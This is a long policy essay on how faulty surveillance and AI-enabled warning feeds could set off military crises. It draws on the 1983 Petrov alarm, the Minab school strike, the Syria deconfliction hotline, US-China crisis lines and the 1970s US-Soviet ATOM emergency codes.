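The satellites viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, so that a burning rocket would stand out against dark space. In *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) think that the sun, the missile fields in Montana and the satellite happened to line up that night, and that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. In a separate study of the warning system, Podvig reports that investigators later blamed software that could not handle such reflections.

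Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He believed that a US first strike would be massive, so five missiles seemed too few. The satellites had been on combat duty only since 1982, and he had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, but Chatham House recounts that this made him more suspicious, because he thought the system could not technically be that reliable in those conditions. Ground radar showed nothing, though this was weak evidence at first because radar could pick up missiles only well after launch. Even so, *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that he told the Associated Press he had been "only 50/50".

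Petrov doubted the warning partly because he believed the United States would not attack with only five missiles. He was using a belief about American intentions to correct a mistake about what the satellite had detected. This worked because the clouds happened to produce a small number of false launches. If they had produced 200, the same reasoning would have pointed towards a real attack, though his doubts about the computer would still have applied.

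How close this came to war is disputed. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, told the AP that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. The satellites may also have alerted the General Staff automatically, in which case Petrov was advising people who already knew about the warning. The popular story that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably overstated. But Chatham House notes that if he had confirmed the attack, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command that readied the system for a launch order.

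### Sisson's four phases

Melanie Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, sets out a general model of how such errors could turn into crises between states. She wrote it as a member of an unofficial US–China dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Her "AI-powered military crisis" has four phases:

1. **Initiation:** a technical failure, or a government's decision to use an AI-enabled system in a provocative or dangerous way.
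2. **Action:** what the AI-enabled system then does, as other states observe it.
3. **Effect:** the resulting harm to people, infrastructure, armed forces or the environment.
4. **Response:** what the harmed state does, from limiting the damage at home to retaliating.

If the response also relies on AI-enabled systems, one of them may fail too and worsen the crisis. Sisson lists three technical failures and four kinds of government use that could start a crisis. The table pairs each of these with a feed error.

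| Sisson's starting point | A feed error that fits |
|---|---|
| Failure: an identifiable error in the model | A detector trained in the desert fails in snow |
| Failure: an unidentifiable error in the model | A confident wrong label that engineers cannot explain |
| Failure: unintentional signal distortion from nature | Sunlight on clouds looks like a rocket (as in 1983, without AI) |
| Use: intentional disruption | A rival spoofs ship positions or poisons training images |
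| Use: intentional destruction | A missile destroys a radar that supplies the feed |
| Use: accidental or unauthorised disruption | A navy's GPS test shifts the reported positions of ships |
| Use: accidental or unauthorised destruction | An intruder who meant only to look around wrecks a warning network |

The action phase suits weapons better than feeds. The other side can see what an armed drone does when it malfunctions, but it sees no sign of an error in a feed until the feed's owner moves its forces, which looks like a deliberate decision. The owner may meanwhile believe it is responding to an attack. Colin Kahl, an American member of the dialogue, adds that outsiders can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not, so the other side would have little reason to suspect a software fault.

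Sisson's list also does not clearly cover people who misread working equipment, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese members, replies that crises rarely arise from machine failures or one side's actions alone and more often involve several parties misreading each other. Sun suggests that crisis channels should include technical means of telling a system failure from a hostile act.

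### When a precaution confirms the alarm

Governments often have to act before they know what a warning means. In May 2024, China held an exercise called Joint Sword-2024A around Taiwan shortly after the island's new president took office. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft but could not tell whether China was sending a political signal, applying pressure or preparing for war. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, uses the exercise to illustrate how leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what a rival intends. They may therefore raise readiness or send more surveillance while they are still unsure. The rival may mistake the higher readiness for preparation to attack and the added surveillance for a search for targets. Phua argues that a sensible precaution can thus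 change the situation leaders are trying to interpret.

In an invented case, country A's feed mistakes three snowploughs at country B's missile base for launchers driving out. A's staff put the chance that B is preparing an attack at 10%, which is far too low to justify a strike but high enough for A to scatter its bombers to other airfields and send a drone towards the border. B's feed correctly detects the bombers and the drone. B has not moved any launchers, so its officers see no defensive reason for A's moves, and they send their real launchers into the forest for safety. A's feed also correctly detects these launchers, and A's staff take this as confirmation of the original alarm.

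Suppose B would send out its launchers 90% of the time if it were planning an attack, and 9% of the time on an ordinary night. Sighting the launchers then multiplies the odds of an attack by ten and raises A's estimate from 10% to 53%. But A's own moves meant this was not an ordinary night. If they had frightened B enough that it would send out its launchers 60% of the time even with no attack planned, the sighting should multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the estimate should rise to about 14%. The images are the same in both cases, so A's staff will reach the lower figure only if they allow for how their bombers looked to B.

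Phua recommends that leaders ask four questions before they act on an AI-enabled warning. They should ask whether others will see the response, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. Calling in more analysts raises little concern on any of the four. Others would see bombers disperse, but dispersal may still be the right choice because bombers that stay at their base are easier to destroy if the warning is true. Phua accepts that waiting would be too dangerous in some crises.

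Something similar happened before the Iran Air shooting. After Iranian gunboats threatened a merchant ship, the Americans sent a helicopter to investigate. One boat fired ten rounds ahead of it, which Cox thinks was probably a warning, but the crew reported that they were under fire. Rogers raced the Vincennes towards the boats and entered Iranian waters. When two boats turned towards his ship, he took this for an attack, and his crew opened fire. Flight 655 took off four minutes later. Crowe wrote that the flight "logically appeared" to have a direct connection with the fight. That may well be how it looked from the Vincennes, but the American response to the gunboats had helped create that impression.

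### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Bloomberg report relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* put the toll at 123 children, while a UN-backed fact-finding mission said the strike killed more than 150 people.

The Americans misidentified the school, apparently because of outdated records rather than software misreading an image. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says an analyst reportedly noted some of the changes as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main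 targeting database. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said senior officers also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

A dispute followed over who was responsible. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Some Pentagon staff had reportedly known within hours.

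The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so its findings about the software come from officials who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg reported that Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Officials also told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI and expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

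Both accounts could be true, because the staff may have relied on a check that Palantir never agreed to provide. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for such inconsistencies, which suggests that the check had been feasible. The reporting does not show that the software chose the school on its own. Officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets. Without the full inquiry, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

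### What better surveillance could prevent

These cases also support the argument for more and better surveillance. The Aegis data on Flight 655 was correct, and satellite images had long shown a school at Minab. After the 1983 alarm, the Soviet Union added a satellite that viewed the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. In the invented case, one clear picture of the snowploughs would have settled the question before any bomber moved.

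Earlier warning can also give leaders more time to check. Radar alone might have given Soviet leaders 15 minutes to decide, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30. Leaders who know they will see an attack coming have less reason to act on the first alarm. But better sensors help more with mistakes about objects than with mistakes about intentions. Even with a perfect picture of B's launchers entering the forest, A would not have known why they were there.

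It is also unclear whether feed errors are likely to start a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger, escalate or prolong a war are still lacking. None of the cases above fills that gap. The 1983 alarm led to no military response, the Vincennes was already in a fight, and the Minab strike came after the US had decided to attack Iran. The snowplough story is concrete, but its probabilities are invented, and Sisson acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to estimate real ones.

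Liao still takes the danger seriously. He wants experts to work out the scenarios "before paying a terrible price", and expects fatal AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophe forces a rethink. He also supports the understanding between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in late 2026, but the two governments did not put it in any written statement. Human involvement did not prevent the Iran Air shooting or, it seems, the Minab strike. Rogers turned the firing key, and the retired US general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision at Minab.

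## Crisis lines between militaries and their record of use

The crew of the Vincennes warned Flight 655 by radio, and the captain took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. Crisis channels are standing arrangements that let militaries reach each other quickly, and they exist partly to ensure that somebody answers. They vary in whom they connect, whether the two sides write or talk, and how quickly a conversation can start.

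| Line | Whom it connects | Medium | How a contact starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow link, 1963 | National leaders | Text, at first by telegraph | One side sends a message |
| Defense Telephone Link (DTL), 2008 | US and Chinese defence ministries | Voice, with video since 2015 | One side requests a call, reportedly 48 hours ahead |
| US–Russian line in Syria, 2015 | Military headquarters in the region | Mostly voice | An officer rings at any hour |
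| India–Pakistan line, more than 50 years old | The two armies' operations chiefs | Voice and short messages | A duty officer lifts the receiver |

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led to the Washington–Moscow link. Steven Miller, in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), writes that the policymakers who had lived through the crisis mainly wanted better control over escalation. In *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), Freeman and McFarland, two scholars of Chinese foreign policy, write that the first link used telegraphs to give each side time "to carefully read and then respond". The two governments used the link dozens of times, and in 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called it "invaluable in major crises". But *Call me, maybe?*, a Founders Pledge investigation for charitable donors, reports a clear theory of how hotlines help and little empirical evidence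 that they do.

A leaders' line suits decisions that only leaders can make, such as whether to end a war, but it works less well for correcting a faulty feed. In the case of the snowploughs that country A mistook for launchers, an officer at country B's base knows what left the garage. Over a leaders' line, that officer's report has to go up to B's leader, across to A's leader and down to A's warning staff. A line between commanders skips most of these steps, but the commanders may have no authority to say anything.

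The DTL operates between those levels. A caller must give 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, reported in 2022 that the two ministries use the line regularly, but only for routine business.

The India–Pakistan line works more like an ordinary telephone. An Indian major or lieutenant colonel is always beside it, and when that officer lifts the receiver, a phone rings 700 km away in Pakistan's army headquarters, as Singh (2025) reported in the Hindustan Times. The operations chiefs have agreed to speak every Tuesday. But brigadiers usually make the call and pass on complaints about ceasefire violations, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2021).

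The Tuesday calls continued through the Kargil war of 1999. India's army chief at the time later wrote that the calls gave useful insight into Pakistani thinking, and the two armies also used them to coordinate the Pakistani withdrawal. In October 2011 the line helped the armies deal with an Indian army helicopter that had strayed into Pakistani territory in bad weather.

A staffed line is useful only if someone decides to use it. In March 2022 a technical fault sent an Indian BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, and as far as the public record shows, neither side used a hotline. Sethi (2024), in *Resilient Nuclear Crisis Communications*, argues that a call to give or seek information should have been common sense. A military line seems best suited to this sort of accident, since neither government wanted a fight over it.

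### The call that stopped an air strike

The clearest case of a crisis line correcting a misread feed comes from Syria and did not involve AI. After Russia sent forces there in September 2015, the Pentagon and the Russian defence ministry agreed on air-safety rules, shared radio frequencies and a 24-hour line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria. Officers called its purpose "deconfliction", which meant keeping the two forces out of each other's way without making them partners.

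On 17 September 2016, US-led aircraft attacked a position near Deir ez-Zor that analysts, watching through drones, took for Islamic State's. They had wrongly labelled one vehicle as Islamic State's, and when it drove into a larger position, they assumed that the fighters there were Islamic State too. One analyst typed into a chat room that the force "can't possibly be ISIL", according to Dawn's *Big blunders behind botched US-led strike in Syria in September*, but the strike went ahead. The targets were probably fighters on the Syrian government's side, which Russia supported. CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) lists confirmation bias and improper labelling among the causes.

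The Americans had told the Russians about the strike beforehand but had given a location several kilometres off. The strikes began at 13:55, and the Russians rang at 14:25, according to the investigation summary that NPR (2016) quoted. Their usual American contact was away. Another officer offered to take a message, but the Russians hung up, called again later and waited on hold. CNN (2016) reported that the strikes continued for 27 minutes after the first call, and that 15 of the 32 strikes took place in that time. NPR's count is 15 of 37. The coalition stopped as soon as the message got through.

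A better-run desk could have saved most of those 27 minutes, but more than half of the strikes took place in the half-hour before the first call. In that time, somebody on the Russian side presumably had to learn of the attack, work out who was carrying it out and tell the officer with the phone, a delay that even a perfect line would not have removed.

The Americans believed the message, even though one of their officials at the ceasefire talks in Geneva had wondered only two months earlier why the Russians were "always lying to us". Robert Hamilton, a US Army colonel who served there, recalls the remark in an essay for the Stanley Center (2022). Stopping the strike carried little risk for the coalition, because its aircraft could return if the Russians proved to be lying. A government that received a similar message during a missile alert would risk much more by believing it.

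The correction came too late to prevent wider damage. The coalition could confirm only 15 deaths, while Russia counted 62. Two days later the Syrian military, which had already violated a new ceasefire, declared it over, according to *Collision Avoidance*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Weiss and Ng 2019).

### Threats and denials in Syria

The line worked at Deir ez-Zor because the Americans had made an honest mistake and wanted to know about it. Many other calls concerned deliberate actions by the other side. In June 2016 Russian aircraft bombed the base at al-Tanf, which the US-led coalition was using. American officers used the hotline to call off the attack, but Russian planes struck again 90 minutes later. In 2017 the Russians repeatedly fired just ahead of advancing American-backed Syrian forces. Russian officers would call or email to say they believed Islamic State was in the area.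 The Americans would reply that their own partners were there, and most of the strikes went ahead anyway. Hamilton believes the Russians were trying to halt the advance. If so, they were only pretending to have mistaken the American-backed forces for Islamic State.

The Russians also used the line to make threats. In mid-2017 their commander in Syria gave the Americans 48 hours to leave al-Tanf or face attack. The American commander, Stephen Townsend, asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and the Russian chose to talk. A young airman on night duty in Qatar had to interpret. Townsend then set up a separate cell for ground operations under Hamilton, with four interpreters. He wanted an interpreter in the room so that he could mute the phone and ask what the Russian had really meant.

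The deadliest test came on 7 February 2018, when Russian mercenaries and Syrian government forces attacked an outpost held by American special forces and their Syrian partners. The American response left hundreds of attackers dead or wounded. According to *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Russia used the line to warn the Americans to leave, the Americans answered that they were staying, and Russia misread their intentions and attacked.

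Steins cites Weiss and Ng, but they write that it was the Americans who repeatedly sent the warnings, and that Russian officers dismissed them and denied any connection with the attackers. Hamilton, who had left the cell by then, also describes an American warning to the Russian headquarters. These accounts are better supported than Steins's. The events Steins describes resemble the threat against al-Tanf, and Steins may have confused the two episodes.

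Whether a better line could have helped depends on which account is right. If Russian officers had misread a reply, clearer procedures might have saved lives, and Steins recommends shared norms for that reason. Better wording would not have helped if they denied that the force was theirs. Weiss and Ng cannot say whether the officers were lying or whether the mercenaries had acted without coordinating with them. Officers can use a line to ask who is responsible for an attack, but the officer who answers may not know or may not want to say.

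The full record is probably better than these episodes suggest. FPRI's *Russian and American De-Confliction Efforts in Syria* (2018) judges the arrangements effective despite some close calls. The Americans used them to manage the risk of clashes with Russia when they bombed sites linked to Syrian chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018. Russia announced several times that it was suspending the line, but according to Weiss and Ng, it never shut down. The two sides also agreed to keep their conversations private, so outsiders may find no trace of a call that prevented a clash, though they can see the result of a failed one, such as a shot-down aircraft.

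When a call fails to stop an attack, the two sides can disagree about whether it was even made. In June 2017 the coalition used the hotline to ask Russia to stop an attack by forces supporting the Syrian government. The attack continued, and a few hours later an American jet shot down a Syrian aircraft that had dropped bombs near the coalition's partners. The Russian defence ministry then claimed that the coalition had not used the line.

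### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India attacked sites in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied responsibility. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a parliamentary panel that India's operations chief informed Pakistan only after the strikes, according to PTI's *Op Sindoor halted only after DGMO talks at Pak's request* (2025). Pakistan could learn from that message what India had hit, but it came too late to help Pakistani radar crews interpret what they were seeing.

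Four days of missile, drone and artillery fire followed. On the morning of 10 May, the Indian operations chief, Rajiv Ghai, received a hotline message asking to talk, he recounts in NDTV's *'Received A Message From Pak'*. India's foreign ministry said instead that the Pakistani High Commission passed on the request at 12:37, The Federal reported. Technical problems delayed the hotline connection, according to The Northlines' *India dismisses Trump's claim of brokering ceasefire deal*. The two chiefs spoke at 15:35 and agreed to stop firing at 17:00.

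By the ministry's times, almost three hours passed between the request and the conversation, even though officers staff the line around the clock. The agreement took effect less than an hour and a half after the conversation began. Within hours India complained of violations, and it sent a hotline message threatening a "fierce and punitive" response to any more. The violations stopped, and the chiefs talked again on 12 May about reducing troops near the border, according to Open Magazine's *The All-Weather Hotline*.

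Accounts differ on how much credit the hotline deserves. Indian officials say that the two militaries settled the matter between themselves. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) concludes that the United States played a major role, especially in the last hours. McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), which draws on 30 interviews with experts and former officials from both countries, also places American diplomacy before the hotline agreement.

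Most likely, political leaders decided to stop, with outside help, and the operations chiefs then settled the hour and the wording. That work was useful because two armies that want to stop firing still need to agree on when, and each needs to hear it from somebody who can give the order. But the operations chiefs could not make the decision to stop over their own line. Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) calls for a discreet channel at the highest political level, arguing that the lack of any means to resolve differences encouraged both sides to escalate.

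### When China answered

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) since 2008. Freeman and McFarland describe how American attempts to make contact have gone.

| Year | Event | What happened to the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The US accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
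| 2001 | A US Navy EP-3 intelligence aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledged radio messages but then ignored them |
| 2020 | China feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reached his counterpart over the DTL |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, could not reach their counterparts |
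| 2023 | The US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its airspace | China's defence minister refused Austin's call over the DTL |

These failures involved more than one line. The DTL did not exist in 1999 or 2001. Freeman and McFarland describe the 2001 delay as an ambassador's unanswered call, while Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered. Either way, an American official spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing after a midair collision.

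Relations have since improved. Austin spoke to a Chinese defence minister in April 2024, the first such contact in almost 18 months, according to DW. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, announced that the two countries would set up new military channels (AP, *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*). By July 2026 a Pentagon official was calling communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026, Stars and Stripes). These contacts are welcome, but friendly talks during a calm period are little evidence of whether anyone would answer a call after a collision.

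The people at each end of a crisis line also matter. President Xi Jinping has removed several members of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and President Trump has dismissed senior American officers. CSIS's *Don't Blink* mentions both in its account of how fragile the channels are.

### Seatbelts for speeders

One explanation for China's silence is that its leaders think crisis lines encourage the behaviour that causes crises. They object to American military operations near China, and they see hotlines and codes of conduct as "seatbelts for speeders" that make the United States feel safe enough to continue. In their view, the United States would be more cautious without them.

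A second explanation is that Chinese officers cannot talk to a foreign military during a crisis until party leaders have approved what they will say, according to Pacific Forum. A junior official who spoke without permission could face charges of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland write that the leadership may need days or longer to agree on a response.

China may also gain from staying silent. Chinese strategists have written about crises as chances to show resolve and build negotiating leverage, and a quick reassuring call would give up some of that advantage. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University adds that China puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open as the United States.

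The need for approval from the top explains delays better than it explains refusals. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said it had declined Austin's call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere", so someone had evidently decided to refuse. The 2020 contact also suggests that China chooses whether to answer. It feared an American attack, wanted to know what the United States intended, and took the call. The Pentagon had already learned of China's fears through unofficial meetings between experts and former officials, so Milley knew what to talk about.

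Six episodes are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that China is more likely to answer when it needs the information. China might therefore be willing to talk about a false alarm in its own feed but not about one in an American feed, even if it could quickly explain the American one.

The seatbelt objection is strongest against a channel that covers American reconnaissance. If the United States could quickly explain that a drone had strayed because of a navigation fault, its drone flights near China would be less risky, which China does not want. The objection is much weaker against a message in which China reports a fault in its own warning radar, since that would not legitimise any American flights.

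The United States has continued to operate near China through more than two decades of unreliable contact, so China's withholding of a reliable line does not seem to have reduced American operations. Freeman and McFarland offer no evidence that these operations increased after any of the agreements. They report what Chinese leaders appear to believe, and that belief could lead China to leave calls unanswered whether or not it is true.

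Freeman and McFarland would keep the lines but expect less of them. They see value in routine contact and in the negotiations that help repair relations after a crisis. They cite the 1950s, when the United States and China held regular talks despite American nuclear threats and the lack of diplomatic relations. The talks may have been little more than hostile exchanges, but historians credit them with lowering the risk of war at several points. Freeman and McFarland also recommend a non-partisan American coordinator who would stay in post when the presidency changes hands.

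A crisis line can do harm if the caller reads too much into an unanswered call. If China leaves most calls unanswered whether or not it is preparing to fight, an unanswered call is only weak evidence of such preparation. American staff who know this record should be less alarmed by silence from Beijing than by silence from a headquarters that normally answers within minutes.

### A text line that needs no reply

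Christian Ruhl, who studies global risks, has proposed a text-only line on which the receiving side could acknowledge a message without formally replying. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Ruhl argues more broadly that the two countries should look to earlier hotlines for ideas about managing AI risks. Freeman and McFarland support the text design. A text system is easier to protect from damage in wartime, and it might get around the Chinese ban on officials talking to foreigners in real time. A junior officer could confirm that a message had arrived without committing the government to anything.

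A receipt without a reply would work best when the message contains the correction. Suppose B's officers see A's bombers dispersing, guess why, and write that the three vehicles leaving their base are snowploughs. A needs no answer, although it still has to decide whether to believe B. But if A asks what the vehicles are, it learns from a receipt only that B has seen the question. The Chinese ship that took the underwater drone in 2016 in effect gave the Americans a receipt with no reply, and kept the drone.

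Text also loses some of what Townsend wanted from an interpreter in the room, such as a judgement about whether a commander is threatening or bluffing. That loss may be acceptable when the problem is a faulty feed. A location, a time and the type of object are easier to check in writing than to catch over a bad connection, and the officers at Deir ez-Zor might have noticed the wrong coordinates sooner if both sides had been looking at the same map reference. A written message also doesn't have to wait for someone the sender knows, because any officer on duty can read it, provided that officer has the authority to wake somebody up.

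### Minutes, hours and days

Time is the main limit on using these lines for feed errors. In Syria, the correction took 27 minutes from the first ring, even though officers were on duty at both ends and the American side was ready to stop. That is nearly all the warning time that satellites were meant to give Soviet leaders in 1983, and almost four times as long as Flight 655 was in the air.

Steins wants states to commit to answering their lines around the clock. That would help, but the Syrian line already ran around the clock, and the Russians still lost 27 minutes because they wanted to speak to a particular person. The American investigation recommended passing critical information to whoever was available. Answering faster also would not shorten the time a government needs to discover the error and approve a message, which in China's case may be the longest part of the delay.

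If the moves and countermoves in the snowplough case are slower, taking several hours, a staffed line between headquarters could interrupt them. The DTL probably could not, because B's launchers would have been in the forest for more than a day by the end of a 48-hour notice period.

A line that takes days is still useful for disputes that last for days, such as an argument over who jammed a ship's navigation. It can also carry advance notice of an exercise or a test, so that the other side's analysts know before their software raises an alarm. But it cannot correct a mistake that somebody will act on within minutes. Then either the watching side has to catch the error itself, with a second sensor or a sceptical officer, or the other side's duty officer must already have permission to send the correction.

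## Agreements to report and share missile-warning data

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union took a step towards such standing permission by agreeing on the wording of certain emergency messages in advance. Their missile-warning arrangements are the closest precedents for telling a rival what a surveillance system shows, although the two countries designed them for missiles and nuclear accidents, not AI-enabled feeds.

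The earliest of these agreements is the accidents agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971. Article 3 requires each government to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems or their communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) listed the agreement as still in force.

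### Six emergency codes

A protocol that took effect on 30 March 1977 set short codes for carrying out this duty over the Washington–Moscow hotline. The sender transmits the word ATOM and a number, and the receiver looks up the full text, which both sides already hold. Drennon (1977), in *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a Pentagon paper for the White House, included the protocol. The two governments may have kept the protocol entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

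| Code | Situation | Does the sender request clarification? |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation | No |
| ATOM 222 | Warning systems have detected unidentified objects | Yes |
| ATOM 333 | The sender has detected interference with its warning systems or their communications | Yes |
| ATOM 444 | The sender's own non-nuclear missile has gone astray and may leave its territory | No |
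| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and might misread the receiver's actions | Yes |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the receiver might misread the sender's actions | No |

A government that receives one of the three requests must urgently send whatever appropriate information it has. As far as outsiders know, China has never promised that much on the Defense Telephone Link. The wording of ATOM 333 is also tactful because it reports interference without naming a culprit, which would suit a case like Long Beach, where the interference probably came from the country that suffered it. ATOM 444 would have suited an accident like the one in 2022, when an Indian missile flew into Pakistan.

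Under this threshold, a government has both a duty and a motive to send ATOM 222 only while it is unsure whether an alarm is real, which may be for only a few minutes. A government that believes it is under attack has little reason to ask its attacker for clarification, and one that has decided the alarm is false no longer sees a risk of war that it must report.

Exchanging hotline messages could quickly use up those minutes. According to Drennon, officers at the Pentagon had to confirm that the president had approved a message before they sent it. A message of two or three sentences could then reach Moscow within five minutes, and translating an official message from Moscow took about ten. The codes shortened the sending and made translation unnecessary, but they didn't speed up the approval.

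On 3 October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit and generated a false warning of a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning and later wrote that it made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

That alarm also exposes a weakness in the wording, because a duty to report unidentified objects does little good if the warning system misidentifies them. The system reported the unknown object as a missile launch and gave a point of impact. AI-enabled feeds could make such errors more common, since a classifier may confidently label even an object it was never trained on.

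### The attack that existed only on a screen

Five weeks later, on 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning display while NORAD was testing its computers. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown explaining the episode to Carter. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and detected none. Officers noticed such mismatches within a minute and concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was false.

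Brown wrote that no American nuclear forces had raised their alert level. But ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The National Security Archive cannot tell whether Soviet intelligence noticed any of this at the time.

The 1971 agreement probably did not require the Americans to report the alarm. The false attack came from NORAD's own computers. No sensor had detected an unidentified object, and nobody had interfered from outside. The agreement covers unidentified objects and interference, but not false alarms that a warning system generates by itself, so it would not cover one caused by a faulty AI-enabled feed. The protocol allows a US–Soviet commission to amend the codes, but the two governments created that commission under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States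 left in 2002. Adding a seventh code for software faults would probably need a new negotiation.

Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev raised the matter himself after reports of the alarm appeared in the American press. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance (1979) told Carter that the Soviet ambassador had delivered Brezhnev's message on 13 November. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He was also disturbed by reports that nobody had told Carter. He wrote that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent".

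No warning system could meet that standard, but Brown had written a decent answer to the question about the mechanism by 21 November. The Soviet embassy did not receive a reply until 4 December. The reply, from a fairly junior State Department official, called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the adviser who had complained of complacency about false alerts, thought the language gratuitously insulting. The Soviets answered that they had raised a natural concern and had not been looking for an argument. NATO allies had received a reasonably accurate briefing on the cause a week before the Soviets got their reply.

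Politics explains part of this. Washington was trying to persuade its allies to accept new nuclear missiles in Europe and did not want to help Moscow argue that American computers were unreliable. A ministry just embarrassed by its targeting software would have the same motive. An agreed form would at least have prevented the quarrel over tone, since it would have covered only facts such as when the alarm began and which aircraft took off.

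Brown had assured Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer made a recurrence impossible, but NORAD's computers produced three more false alerts the following May and June. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the June alerts to a different cause, a faulty chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, and bomber crews started their engines in response.

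NORAD then changed the filler so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. The same fix would work for any AI-enabled feed that shares a network with test or exercise data. Hart and Goldwater still expected more false alerts and thought the country would have to rely on its officers to recognise them.

### The ban on interfering with satellites

The 1971 agreement obliges the two governments to report interference but does not forbid it. In the Interim Agreement of 1972, which limited missile launchers, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification". The phrase covers satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check compliance with a treaty. The text reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) also prohibits deliberate concealment that impedes such checks, but it allows each side to continue its existing construction and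 assembly practices. The ABM Treaty contains the same ban on interference.

The concealment clause shows that rivals will sometimes give up a kind of deception. They agreed to it because each wanted to count the other's missiles and had to let its own be counted in return. But in a crisis, a side that stopped hiding its mobile launchers from a feed used to find them would get nothing for it.

The ban on interference outlived the ABM Treaty because the New START treaty of 2010 repeated it. New START expired on 5 February 2026, which ended its ban, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* had warned. Russia has said it will keep to the treaty's central limits as long as the United States does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). But those limits cover warheads and the missiles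 and bombers that carry them, so observing them does not protect satellites.

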